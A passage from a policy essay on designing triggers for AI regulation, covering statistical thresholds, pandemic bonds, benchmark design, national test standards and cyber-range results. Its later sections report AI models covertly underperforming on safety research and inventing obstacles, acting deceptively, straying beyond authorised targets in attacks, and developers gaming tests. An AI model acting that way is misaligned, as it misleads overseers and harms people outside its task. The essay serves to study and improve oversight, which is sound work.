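The figure of 4 hazardous models in 200 is invented. Nobody knows the real number, because counting hazardous models would take a test that finds all of them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. It mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to derive common limits for AI companies from expected harm. Public incident data helped to calibrate its model of cyberattacks, but the evidence on biological weapons was too thin to support a numerical limit.

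The same test, with the same 90% and 95%, gives very different results as the base rate changes:

| Hazardous models in 200 | Alarms correct after one test | After two independent tests | After two tests that share half their false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 62% | 13% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% | 39% |
| 20 | 67% | 97% | 77% |

If a miss is twice as bad as a delay, the authority should ignore a single alarm in the top two rows and act on it in the bottom row, even though the test and the flagged model are the same in every row.

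An authority can ask how common hazardous models would have to be for a failed test to justify action. A failed test multiplies the odds of danger by 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. If a miss does twice as much harm as a false alarm, the authority needs odds of at least 1 to 2 after the test. That requires odds of 1 to 36 before it, or one hazardous model in 37. If a miss does 100 times as much harm, one in 1,801 is enough. Experts could disagree about whether more than one model in 37 is hazardous, but probably fewer would put the figure below one in 1,800. Not knowing the base rate is therefore a smaller obstacle where a miss would be catastrophic and a delay would do little harm.

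The factor of 18 is also uncertain, because measuring sensitivity requires models known to be hazardous. Any threshold therefore depends on a guess about how common hazardous models are. An authority should publish that guess alongside the threshold and revise both as results come in, especially since a base rate estimated from one generation of models may be wrong for the next.

### Testing again every month

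So far each model has faced one test, but an authority may check the same condition every month. Suppose a harmless model has a 5% chance of failing each time, for instance because of sampling error in its test score. The chance that it passes all twelve tests in a year is 0.95^12, or 54%, so it has a 46% chance of setting off at least one false alarm.

*A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) reports the same effect in simulations of an honest developer. With four audits, each with a 5% error rate, between 16.5% and 19.5% of the runs contained a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among the audits, reduced this to at most 6.5%. It would allow each of twelve monthly tests an error rate of about 0.4%.

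This correction is easy to apply, but it makes each test less sensitive, and someone has to set the number of tests in advance. It also treats each month's result separately, so a model that narrowly passes twelve times in a row never meets the trigger, even if the twelve results together are strong evidence against it.

Sequential testing handles this by adding up evidence as it arrives. One version works like a series of bets against the model being harmless. Suppose the condition is that a model misbehaves in more than 10% of sessions. A score starts at 1, and the tester multiplies it by 2.8 after each session with misbehaviour and by 0.8 after each clean one. If the true rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. Ville's inequality shows that the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how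 long testing continues or how often anyone checks the score. If the model misbehaves in 30% of sessions, the score takes a little over 20 sessions on average to reach 20.

### An alarm built from individual reports

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) uses sequential tests to detect whether a system disproportionately harms some group when the only evidence is a stream of complaints from individuals. The method compares each group's share of the complaints with its share of the people exposed to the system. It flags a group once the evidence shows it is over-represented by more than a chosen factor, β. A Bonferroni correction across the groups keeps the chance of ever wrongly flagging any group below a set level, which was 10% in the paper's experiments.

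Dai and colleagues first tried this on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, submitted to the US vaccine safety database after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports covered 29 groups defined by age and sex. With β = 2, the betting version would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Raising β to 3 would have delayed the alarm for the young men by only 19 reports, to 5 April. Later studies confirmed that young men had the highest risk. Dai and colleagues knew in hindsight to look for myocarditis, but they suggest that case studies published in early 2021 could have pointed an administrator to it.

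A small change in the threshold can greatly delay an alarm, as Dai and colleagues' other data set shows. It covers 183,000 people whom three large US lenders refused a mortgage in 2019, in 115 groups by race, sex and age. The harm was a refusal despite a healthy ratio of debt to income. Nobody had collected complaints, so the researchers simulated them. When people with healthier finances were more likely to complain, the betting test needed an average of 638 reports to raise an alarm at β = 1.2. At β = 1.8 it needed 16,425, more than 25 times as many, and in one of the 100 trials it had raised no alarm after 40,000. The groups it flagged had 1.98 times the average rate of harm at β = 1.8, compared with 1.70 times at β = 1.2.

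The guarantee against false alarms applies to over-representation among the *reports*, and some groups complain more readily than others. If no group's ratio of reports to actual harm is more than *b* times the average, a flagged group's true rate of harm is at least β/*b* times the average. With β = 1.75 and *b* = 1.25, that is at least 1.4 times the average. But *b* cannot be determined from the reports alone. In one simulation where people with worse finances complained more, the groups that a faster but less rigorous test flagged first had a true rate of harm averaging only 5% above normal.

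*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that reports from individuals can reveal harms in AI systems, and that aggregating these reports makes them actionable. A regulator could use this method to check whether teenagers are over-represented among people who report psychological harm from a chatbot. It would need to know what share of the chatbot's users are teenagers, and the company may be the only one with that figure. An organised campaign could also trigger an alert by filing complaints in bulk, unless somebody checks that the reports are genuine.

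### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

A trigger designed to avoid false positives can fail in the opposite direction. After the slow international response to the 2014 Ebola epidemic, the World Bank created a fund to get money quickly to the poorest countries in an outbreak. In 2017 it sold $320 million of bonds and arranged $105 million of similar contracts called swaps. Investors received regular payments, but would lose some or all of their capital if an outbreak met certain conditions. For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these, all of which had to hold:

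- at least 250 cases on a rolling count;
- at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank;
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began;
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20% of the cases;
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries;
- exponential growth in cases in the borrowing countries, as calculated by an outside firm, AIR Worldwide.

The rules for Ebola were similar. They would pay $45 million after 250 confirmed deaths if at least 20 people had died in a second country, according to *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025). An outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018. Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*, a running log of the bonds, records that deaths had passed the level for a payout by December. By late July 2019, about 1,700 people had died. But the only deaths outside the country were four in Uganda,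 which Madhav and colleagues trace to a family that had crossed the border for treatment. The outbreak ended in 2020 without a payout from the bonds.

Michael Bennett of the World Bank told Strohecker, a Reuters reporter, that the bonds were meant for cross-border events. Madhav and colleagues likewise think that critics should have criticized the choice of which outbreaks to cover more than the details of the trigger. That reading of the contract is correct, but the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had made a broader promise. Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (2020) quotes Kim saying in 2017 that when Ebola struck, cash would go out "with the first case", so the outbreak was a false negative by the standard he set.

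COVID-19 did meet the conditions, but late. The 12-week wait ran until the last week of March 2020. AIR's first calculation, reported on 9 April, showed that cases were not growing fast enough. Artemis suggests that the slowdown in China, which counted as a borrowing country, may have hidden the acceleration elsewhere. The next calculation showed that the growth condition had been met since 31 March, and AIR announced on 17 April that the trigger was met. Ten days later the fund allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries, and it had transferred all the money by the end of September. The Centre for Disaster Protection's *The future of pandemic financing* points out that 59 of the poorest countries already had cases when the trigger was met.

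The cost of a false negative can grow while the authority waits for better evidence, which lowers the probability at which it should act. The Center for Global Development, for example, cites an estimate that an effective response to the 2014 Ebola epidemic would have cost $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million one month after that.

Each condition on the list looks reasonable by itself, and each protected the investors, who lost their capital when the bonds paid out. Madhav and colleagues think the growth test may have been there to show that an epidemic was still getting worse and that the money would still be needed. But when a trigger requires every condition to hold, each added condition makes it more likely to miss a genuine emergency. If each of six conditions would hold in 90% of genuine emergencies, independently of the others, all six would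 hold in only 53% of them (0.9^6). An AI trigger would have the same problem if its drafters added a condition to answer each objection from industry.

The fund also had a separate pool of cash, which its steering body could release without all the conditions being met. That pool paid $50 million towards the Congo outbreak in 2019, when the bonds paid nothing. Its successor, the Pandemic Fund (2025), relies even more on judgment, because the main trigger for its emergency money is a World Health Organization (WHO) declaration of an international health emergency. The WHO declared one for COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, eleven weeks before the bonds' trigger was met, and another for the Congo outbreak in July 2019, nearly a year after it began. allAfrica reports that the Pandemic Fund has since approved grants for an Ebola outbreak in Central and Eastern Africa after a declaration on 17 May 2026.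 Madhav and colleagues warn that the WHO has not applied its declaration criteria consistently, and that officials may become more or less willing to declare an emergency once money depends on it.

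## Using a failed benchmark as the trigger

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. It can supply evidence before anyone is harmed, whereas the World Bank's pandemic bonds could not pay out until enough people had died. An authority can also run a benchmark whenever it wants. The result is a number, so the condition for action is easy to write precisely. But developers control much of what goes into that number, and a model may behave differently in use than on a test.

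### Why safety tests and capability tests need different precautions

A safety test measures whether a model behaves acceptably, for example by refusing to help with a crime, and a low score meets the trigger. A capability test measures whether the model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network, and a high score meets the trigger.

A developer that could lose a product over a safety test will prepare for it thoroughly, perhaps so thoroughly that the score reflects little besides the preparation. On a capability test, the same developer benefits from a low score and can get one without cheating, by giving the model little time, poor tools or a careless prompt. Both practices lead to false negatives, but the authority has to guard against too much preparation for safety tests and too little effort on capability tests.

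So far, developers have mostly advertised high capability scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model launched in September 2026, reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities. Such scores attract customers, but an authority should not assume that developers will try as hard to score well once a high score can delay a release.

### From a danger to a score

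The designer first has to decide what the test will stand for. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, for example, defines a "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

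A direct test of whether a model can attack critical systems would mean attacking real ones, so testers use replicas, and the results depend heavily on the replica. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the outside testing firm Irregular, found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The UK's AI Security Institute saw the same model take over a hardened network in every completed run. Both findings can be correct, because "hardened" covers many levels of defence. A legal condition should therefore describe the defences or name the replica.

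The test also needs items (questions or tasks) that developers have not trained on. Public items easily end up in training data. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's technical report, in which the company confirms that it trained GPT-4 on data from two mathematics benchmarks. New items can change scores a lot. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, the model that scored 100% on ExploitBench scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Part of the gap may be because the newer vulnerabilities are harder to exploit. The old version was no longer useful for comparing models in any case, because a model had already reached the maximum score.

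A benchmark score also depends on the setup, including the harness, the software that gives a model its tasks, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles with no stated rules, tests reasoning, not danger, but it illustrates how much the setup matters. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% only with a "provider adapter", a harness adapted to the company's models. On the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz. The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and 99.9% with the adapter. The harness may not explain that whole difference, because the two runs also used different reasoning-effort settings, as the news site EconoTimes (2026) points out.

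If a law had set a threshold of 85% on such a test, GPT-6.2 Astra would have met it on one setup and missed it by a wide margin on the other. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) treats the lower figure as the more honest one. That is reasonable for comparing models but wrong for a capability trigger, because anyone who wants to misuse a model can also build a better harness. A capability test should use the best setup the testers can find within a stated budget, while a safety test should use the setup that customers get.

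The answers then have to be scored. When there are thousands of them, another language model usually does this, and its mistakes shift the result. Suppose 92% of the tested model's answers are acceptable, and the grader rejects all the bad answers but also 4% of the good ones. The tested model will score 0.92 × 0.96, or about 88%, and miss a 90% pass mark that it should have met. An authority can estimate such errors by having people score a sample of the same answers. Prandi and colleagues did something similar when they used a language model to classify test questions, comparing its labels with human labels on a sample of 597.

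The scoring rule also has to fit the danger. Where a single success is enough to do harm, the test should record whether any of a fixed number of attempts succeeds, because an average refusal rate is of little use. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards), which would clear a pass mark of 90%. But if each of ten different jailbreaks had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried them all would have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.915^10) of succeeding at least once.

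### Sampling error and the pass mark

Even a well-designed test has only so many items, so the score depends partly on luck. Suppose a safety test has 1,000 items and a pass mark of 90%. A model's true rate, *p*, is the share of acceptable answers it would give to an endless supply of similar items. Its score on *n* independent items will typically differ from *p* by about one standard error:

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

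On a 1,000-item benchmark with a 90% pass mark, the score of a model with a true rate of 91% has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. The model should pass but will fail about 12% of the time. A model with a true rate of 89% should fail but will pass about 17% of the time.

The authority can set the pass mark higher than the rate it actually wants, or use more items. This table gives the chance of passing under each option:

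| True rate | 1,000 items, pass mark 90% | 1,000 items, pass mark 91.7% | 4,000 items, pass mark 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 17% | Under 1% | 2% |
| 90% | 53% | 4% | 51% |
| 91% | 88% | 24% | 99% |
| 93% | Over 99% | 95% | Over 99% |

The higher pass mark almost eliminates undeserved passes, but a model needs a true rate of about 93% to be reasonably sure of passing. That margin counts uncertainty about the score against the developer, which suits a condition for releasing a model. If the authority wants to withdraw a model already in use, it may prefer to count the uncertainty against itself and act only when the score is 88.3% or lower. A model with a true rate of exactly 90% would then have about a 4% chance of meeting the trigger. The right margin depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on how common dangerous models are.

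When OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra before release, it took precautions because preliminary tests could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. It did not wait for proof that the model had reached that level.

These calculations assume that the items are independent, and they rarely are. A test writer who needs 1,000 items may write 100 scenarios and reword each one ten times. A model that mishandles one version will probably mishandle several of the others, so each rewording provides less new information than a new scenario would. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

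design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Here *m* is the number of items in each group and *r* is the correlation between items in the same group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the 1,000 items give only about as much precision as 357 independent ones. The model at 91% now fails about a quarter of the time, and the one at 89% passes about 28% of the time. More rewordings of the same scenarios would hardly help. The authority needs more scenarios, or at least a pass mark that accounts for the grouping.

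Finally, the rules must specify whether a developer may retake the test. If the model at 89% is tested three times with new items, its chance of passing at least once rises from 17% to about 43%. Banning retests would be too harsh, since a developer that has fixed a problem needs a way to prove it. A sensible compromise is to allow a retest only after a documented change to the model, use new items each time, and raise the pass mark with each attempt.

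Extending a test is different from starting it again. The AI Security Institute has released a tool called optstop that continues a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough, which saves money on clear cases. The stopping rule has to be set beforehand, or whoever runs the test can stop when the score suits them.

### China's 90% pass mark

China has put a test of this kind into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), requires at least 90% of a model's output to be free of 31 listed risks. These include incitement to subvert state power, discrimination, breaches of trade secrets and, for services such as medical information, serious inaccuracy.

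The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and must update it at least once a month. The bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each other risk. An assessor draws at least 1,000 questions at random and has people judge the model's answers. A second check, also of at least 1,000 questions, uses keywords or classification software. The model has to reach 90% on both checks.

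Requiring two passes works like a safety margin. If the checks used independent samples and judged answers the same way, a model with a true rate of 89% would pass both only about 3% of the time, but a model at 91% would fail at least one about 23% of the time.

A model that refused to answer anything would do very well on this test, so the standard adds two others. The provider writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, including questions about China's political system, history and culture. The assessor draws at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Few safety tests penalise excessive caution so directly, and other countries could copy this part without adopting China's list of forbidden content. But a sample of 300 is small enough that a model whose true refusal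 rate is 94% would pass the 95% requirement more than a quarter of the time.

The overall pass mark also allows failures concentrated in a few risks. If a bank of 2,000 questions had 50 on each political risk, a model could give unacceptable answers to every question about three of those risks and score 92.5% overall. A separate minimum for each risk would prevent this, but 50 questions are too few to measure any one risk well.

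Most of these figures come from a forerunner, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), which China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published in February 2024. It allowed providers to assess themselves or hire someone else to do it. A self-assessment needed the signatures of the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts of the work. The signatures show who is responsible for a false report, but they do not help an outsider check the result. TC260 also told providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons, but the test's 31 named risks include none of these dangers.

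The 2025 standard also suggests that developers keep a bank of questions that provoke risky output, use it to improve the model, and then test the model again. This is good practice, but the rules on question banks include no instruction to keep those questions out of the official assessment. If some questions appear in both, the model may have learned their answers. A regulator could solve this by keeping its own question bank.

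### A classified test in the United States

At the other extreme, the US government's hacking test is classified. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 sets up the test, and a model that reaches the threshold set by the National Security Agency (NSA) becomes a "covered frontier model". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) considers this section the most consequential part of the order for AI developers.

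There are good reasons to keep such a test secret. Its tasks may contain working attacks on software that people still use. Secrecy also prevents a developer from training a model to do badly on the tasks while keeping its other hacking skills, and it stops the tasks from leaking into training data through the internet.

But outsiders can't check a classified result. A developer that disagrees with its designation may be unable to tell whether the NSA made a scoring mistake or used an unusual harness, and the public can't tell whether the NSA applies the same threshold to every company. The Congressional Research Service also warns that the government might define covered models too narrowly, and that a central collection of sensitive model details and cyber-threat data would attract attackers.

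Secrecy may not prevent gaming either. The order lets developers ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. A developer that asked about a series of slightly different models could estimate the threshold, unless the government limited the number of requests.

The secrecy does little damage for now, because the framework is voluntary and a designation leads only to early government access. It would be much harder to defend if the same score could block a release. An authority could then publish the test's error rates, release old tasks once the flaws in them have been fixed, and let security-cleared experts from outside the NSA repeat the test.

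### The UK cyber range and its setup error

The UK's AI Security Institute publishes more about its tests. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's small, weakly defended cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to break into. That range had a deliberately planted way in. The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a better-defended imitation of a company's network, with no planted way in. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

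The range lasted exactly one round of testing. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had succeeded in every completed run:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 (a fault cut short a twelfth) | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

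Twelve runs are enough here, even though they are far fewer than the 1,000 questions discussed earlier. A model with a success rate below 78% would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. If the danger is that a model can take over a network at all, even a few successes are enough to show it.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, which makes the results harder to interpret. The models had no login credentials, but they effectively started as attackers who already had a foothold. The results would therefore meet a trigger that required a model to get from a foothold to control of the network, but not one that required it to break in from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately.

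The error helped the models, so it casts doubt only on the successes. GPT-5.6 Sol failed even with the extra access, which makes its failure stronger evidence, though the institute notes that more time, a larger budget or different prompts might have changed the result. A trigger should include a rule, set in advance, for handling setup errors. A reasonable rule would discard results that the error could have produced, keep the rest, and require a repeat test within a fixed number of days.

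The institute also tested the models without their cyber safeguards and with nobody defending the network. This is the right way to measure what a model can do, since thieves could run stolen weights without safeguards, but it doesn't show whether an ordinary customer could use the public version to attack a company. The institute calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and the range had no cloud systems or real users.

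OpenAI had already classed both models as Critical, and the institute's results support that. According to Thesis9, OpenAI offers the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cyber requests only to approved security users, and monitors them. So a capability result can lead to limits on who gets access, with no need to withdraw the model.

### A release that failed alignment tests

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, because of its results on alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer and users intend. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI's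 own staff cannot use a model until it passes a "blocking" alignment evaluation.

The case is good evidence that a developer will accept the consequences of a failed test when it decides to take the test seriously. It is weaker evidence that a legal trigger would work, because OpenAI chose the standards, ran the tests and made the decision. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and a regulator would want to know whether it faced new tests or the ones its predecessor had failed.

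### How developers can game a test

A developer can pass a benchmark by training on its test items or close imitations of them. The best way to catch this is to have someone else write a test of the same tendency. For example, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Later, in September, the AI Security Institute reported that in its own simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models.

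This suggests that a regulator relying only on OpenAI's figure would have been too optimistic. It doesn't prove that OpenAI trained the model on its evaluation, because the two tests cover different situations and a model can improve in one and get worse in another. An authority should keep a set of items that no developer has seen and compare a model's scores on those with its scores on the published items. A model that does far better on the published ones has probably learned the test.

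A developer can also choose which version to submit. Suppose it privately tests ten versions of a model, each with a true rate of 89%, on items like the official ones. If it submits the best-scoring version and reports that private result, it has about an 84% chance of showing a pass. An official test on new items removes this advantage, because the chosen version outscored the others only by luck.

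The version that passes may also differ from the one that customers receive. The AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards. That change was toward safety, but testing before release doesn't guarantee that later changes will be. An authority can record the hash of the tested weights, along with the system instructions and safeguard settings, and compare them with what the developer deploys. A safety result should lapse if they no longer match.

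Poor effort on a capability test is harder to detect, since a low score could be genuine. The authority or an independent tester should therefore run these tests, with a budget comparable to what the developer spends on its own demonstrations. The ARC-AGI-3 results support this precaution, since GPT-6.2 Astra gained 30 points from a harness adapted to OpenAI's models.

### When the product behaves differently under test

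Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-documented precedent for a product that detected when it was being tested. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation accusing the company of installing software that detected official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests of the same kind would never have found the problem. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed it because they fitted cars with portable instruments and drove them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen admitted what it had done after regulators threatened to withhold approval of the next year's models.

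Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to cheat emissions tests. An AI model can learn to behave differently in some situations without anyone intending it, so a developer's good faith is less reassuring than a carmaker's would be.

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) describes an example that OpenAI found in its own model, GPT-6 Astra. Staff had noticed the model abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, some presented as safety research and others as research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on the safety tasks and about 16% on the others, without disclosing that it was doing less. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Astra's gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, and OpenAI did not find the exact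 cause.

These were research tasks, not tests for regulators. OpenAI associates the drop with the model's ethical doubts, and thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many such tasks. Still, a model with ethical doubts about hacking might similarly do less than its best on a hacking test. If a capability trigger on these coding tasks were set at 14%, the model would have met it under only one of the two descriptions.

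OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, but comparing matched tasks revealed it. An authority can do the same by giving a model the same problem under several descriptions, such as a competition, routine maintenance and an official evaluation, and treating the best result as the measure of its ability. It should count open refusals separately from failed attempts, because a refusal is not evidence that the model lacks the ability. Testing several versions saved during training would also help, because a sudden drop in a skill that had been improving needs an explanation. None of this works if the model holds back equally under every description.

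For safety tests, the equivalent of driving on the road is examining a random sample of real use, with personal details removed. If a model gives unacceptable answers in 2% of test conversations but 8% of comparable real ones, the test is flawed, whatever the cause.

### When the authority moves the pass mark

Regulators can game a test too. An authority under pressure from industry might lower the pass mark once it sees that an important company will fail, or raise it to punish a company it dislikes. In response to the Volkswagen scandal, for example, the European Union added road tests for new types of car from 2017, but the European Commission initially allowed those cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, and the EU's General Court ruled in 2018 that the Commission had no power to loosen the limit. A higher court set that ruling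 aside in 2022 because the cities had no standing to sue.

The Commission had a respectable argument, since measurements vary more on the road than in a laboratory and some margin is necessary. But outsiders struggled to tell how much of the 2.1 was measurement error and how much was a concession to carmakers. A published calculation like the one for sampling error would have made the two easier to separate.

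An authority should therefore publish the pass mark and the reasons for it before any developer takes the test, and apply later changes only to later models. It should also date each version of the test. Constantin mentions revisions to five metrics after GPT-6 Astra's launch, and a trigger that refers only to "the score" would not specify which figure counts.

For a classified test, the authority could put the items, the scoring rule and the threshold in one file and publish the file's hash. Nobody could read the contents from the hash, but a court or a parliamentary committee could later recompute it from the file and confirm that the threshold had not changed.

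### Do test results carry over into use?

Many well-known benchmarks do not cover the dangers that regulators care about. Prandi and colleagues collected 194,955 questions from six of them and compared each with the capabilities and tendencies listed in the code of practice for the EU AI Act. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned a tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

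The choice of benchmarks explains part of this. Two of the six, a general knowledge exam and a test of social bias, contributed 89% of the questions, and most of the others also measure knowledge or reasoning. Specialised tests of hacking and loss of control exist, but the study did not include them. It is therefore a strong argument against using popular benchmarks as a legal trigger, but a weaker one against using benchmarks in general.

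Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) make the more fundamental objection in *Beyond Benchmarks*. They argue that a good score does not guarantee safe behaviour after release, and that rules based on benchmarks will certify unsafe systems. Engineers expect a car that survives a crash at 100 kilometres an hour to survive one at 60 because they understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models, which can refuse one request and comply with another that means the same thing.

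To demonstrate this, they presented 160 harmful requests from an existing safety test to 11 models, each in 20 slightly different formats. The changes were as small as a switch from lower to upper case. Another language model judged the 35,200 responses. Most models' safety scores varied by at least 5 percentage points between formats, and Mixtral 8x7B's varied by as much as 20. Some of this variation is chance, but a median of 24% of the pairs of formats differed significantly, compared with about 5% expected from chance alone.

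The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and newer ones may be more consistent. But the finding is a serious problem for any pass mark, because adding questions does not reduce this variation. With 1,000 questions in a single format, the sampling error is around 1 point, while the choice of format may shift the score by several times that.

Stanovsky and colleagues propose regulating AI by use instead of by benchmark. High-risk applications such as medical diagnosis would need a human in the loop and audits of real output, and lower-risk ones would need warnings to users. Audits of real output are a good idea, but this approach is a poor fit for a general-purpose model that can help someone hack a network, because there may be no responsible human in the loop and a warning will not deter the attacker.

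The best reply to their objection is that it applies mainly to passing. A model that refuses 1,000 dangerous requests may still comply with the next one. But if it complies with 100 of them, the test has shown that the behaviour is possible, just as a successful attack on a cyber range would, and no theory of generalisation is needed. An authority can therefore act on a failure without treating a pass as proof of safety. It can also run each item in many formats and count the worst result, so that the inconsistency Stanovsky and colleagues found becomes part of what the test measures.

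A failed benchmark can be a false positive, since a model that misbehaves in an artificial setting with its safeguards off may do no harm in the version customers use. Before restricting a product already on the market, the authority should rerun the failed items on the released version, with its safeguards on, and check whether the answers would help someone do harm.

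## Using observed exploitation as the trigger

A benchmark measures how a model behaves in a test, so people can dispute whether the result carries over into real use. Observed exploitation leaves less room for that dispute, but the evidence tends to arrive late. The stronger it is, the more damage the attackers have usually done already, so an authority has to decide how much proof to require before acting.

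### Five grades of evidence

| Grade | What an authority can check | When it arrives | Errors it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Who is making it and whether the details fit together | Within hours | False positives from hoaxes, honest mistakes and rivals |
| Demonstration | The full prompts and outputs, the model version and its settings | Often before any attack | False positives, if the output is harmless or the one success in hundreds of attempts |
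| Independent reproduction | Whether a second team gets the same result, and how often | Days or weeks after the demonstration | False negatives, if the weakness works only occasionally or the developer has changed the model |
| Use by a real attacker | Logs kept by the developer and the victim | Often weeks or months after the attack | False negatives, because attackers hide; disputes about who was responsible |
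| Confirmed harm | Medical, financial or police records | Sometimes months later, sometimes never | False negatives, if nobody connects the harm with the AI system |

Events do not have to pass through these grades in order. The first sign of a weakness may be a strange entry in a victim's log, with no earlier claim or demonstration.

Testers can easily give up on a reproduction too soon. Suppose a jailbreak works in 5% of attempts. A team that tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no success (0.95^10) and may dismiss a genuine report. The team would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. An honest researcher can also look like a fraud if the developer quietly fixes the flaw and has not kept the version in the report.

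Independent reproduction is the strongest evidence an authority can hope to get before an attack. A law that lets the authority act only once there is a real attacker is too slow for a danger like help with a biological weapon, but it may be reasonable for ordinary fraud, where the losses are smaller and often recoverable.

### The US catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect US civilian government networks, has kept a public catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities since November 2021. When CISA adds a software flaw, federal agencies have to deal with it by a deadline. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for an entry:

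1. The flaw has a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software vulnerability.
2. There is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it in the wild.
3. There is a clear action for the affected organisation to take, such as installing an update.

CISA's second condition is met when someone runs malicious code on a system without its owner's permission. CISA does not require confirmed harm, so a failed attack counts, even one on a honeypot (a decoy computer set up to attract intruders). Scanning for the flaw, researching it or publishing code that demonstrates it does not count.

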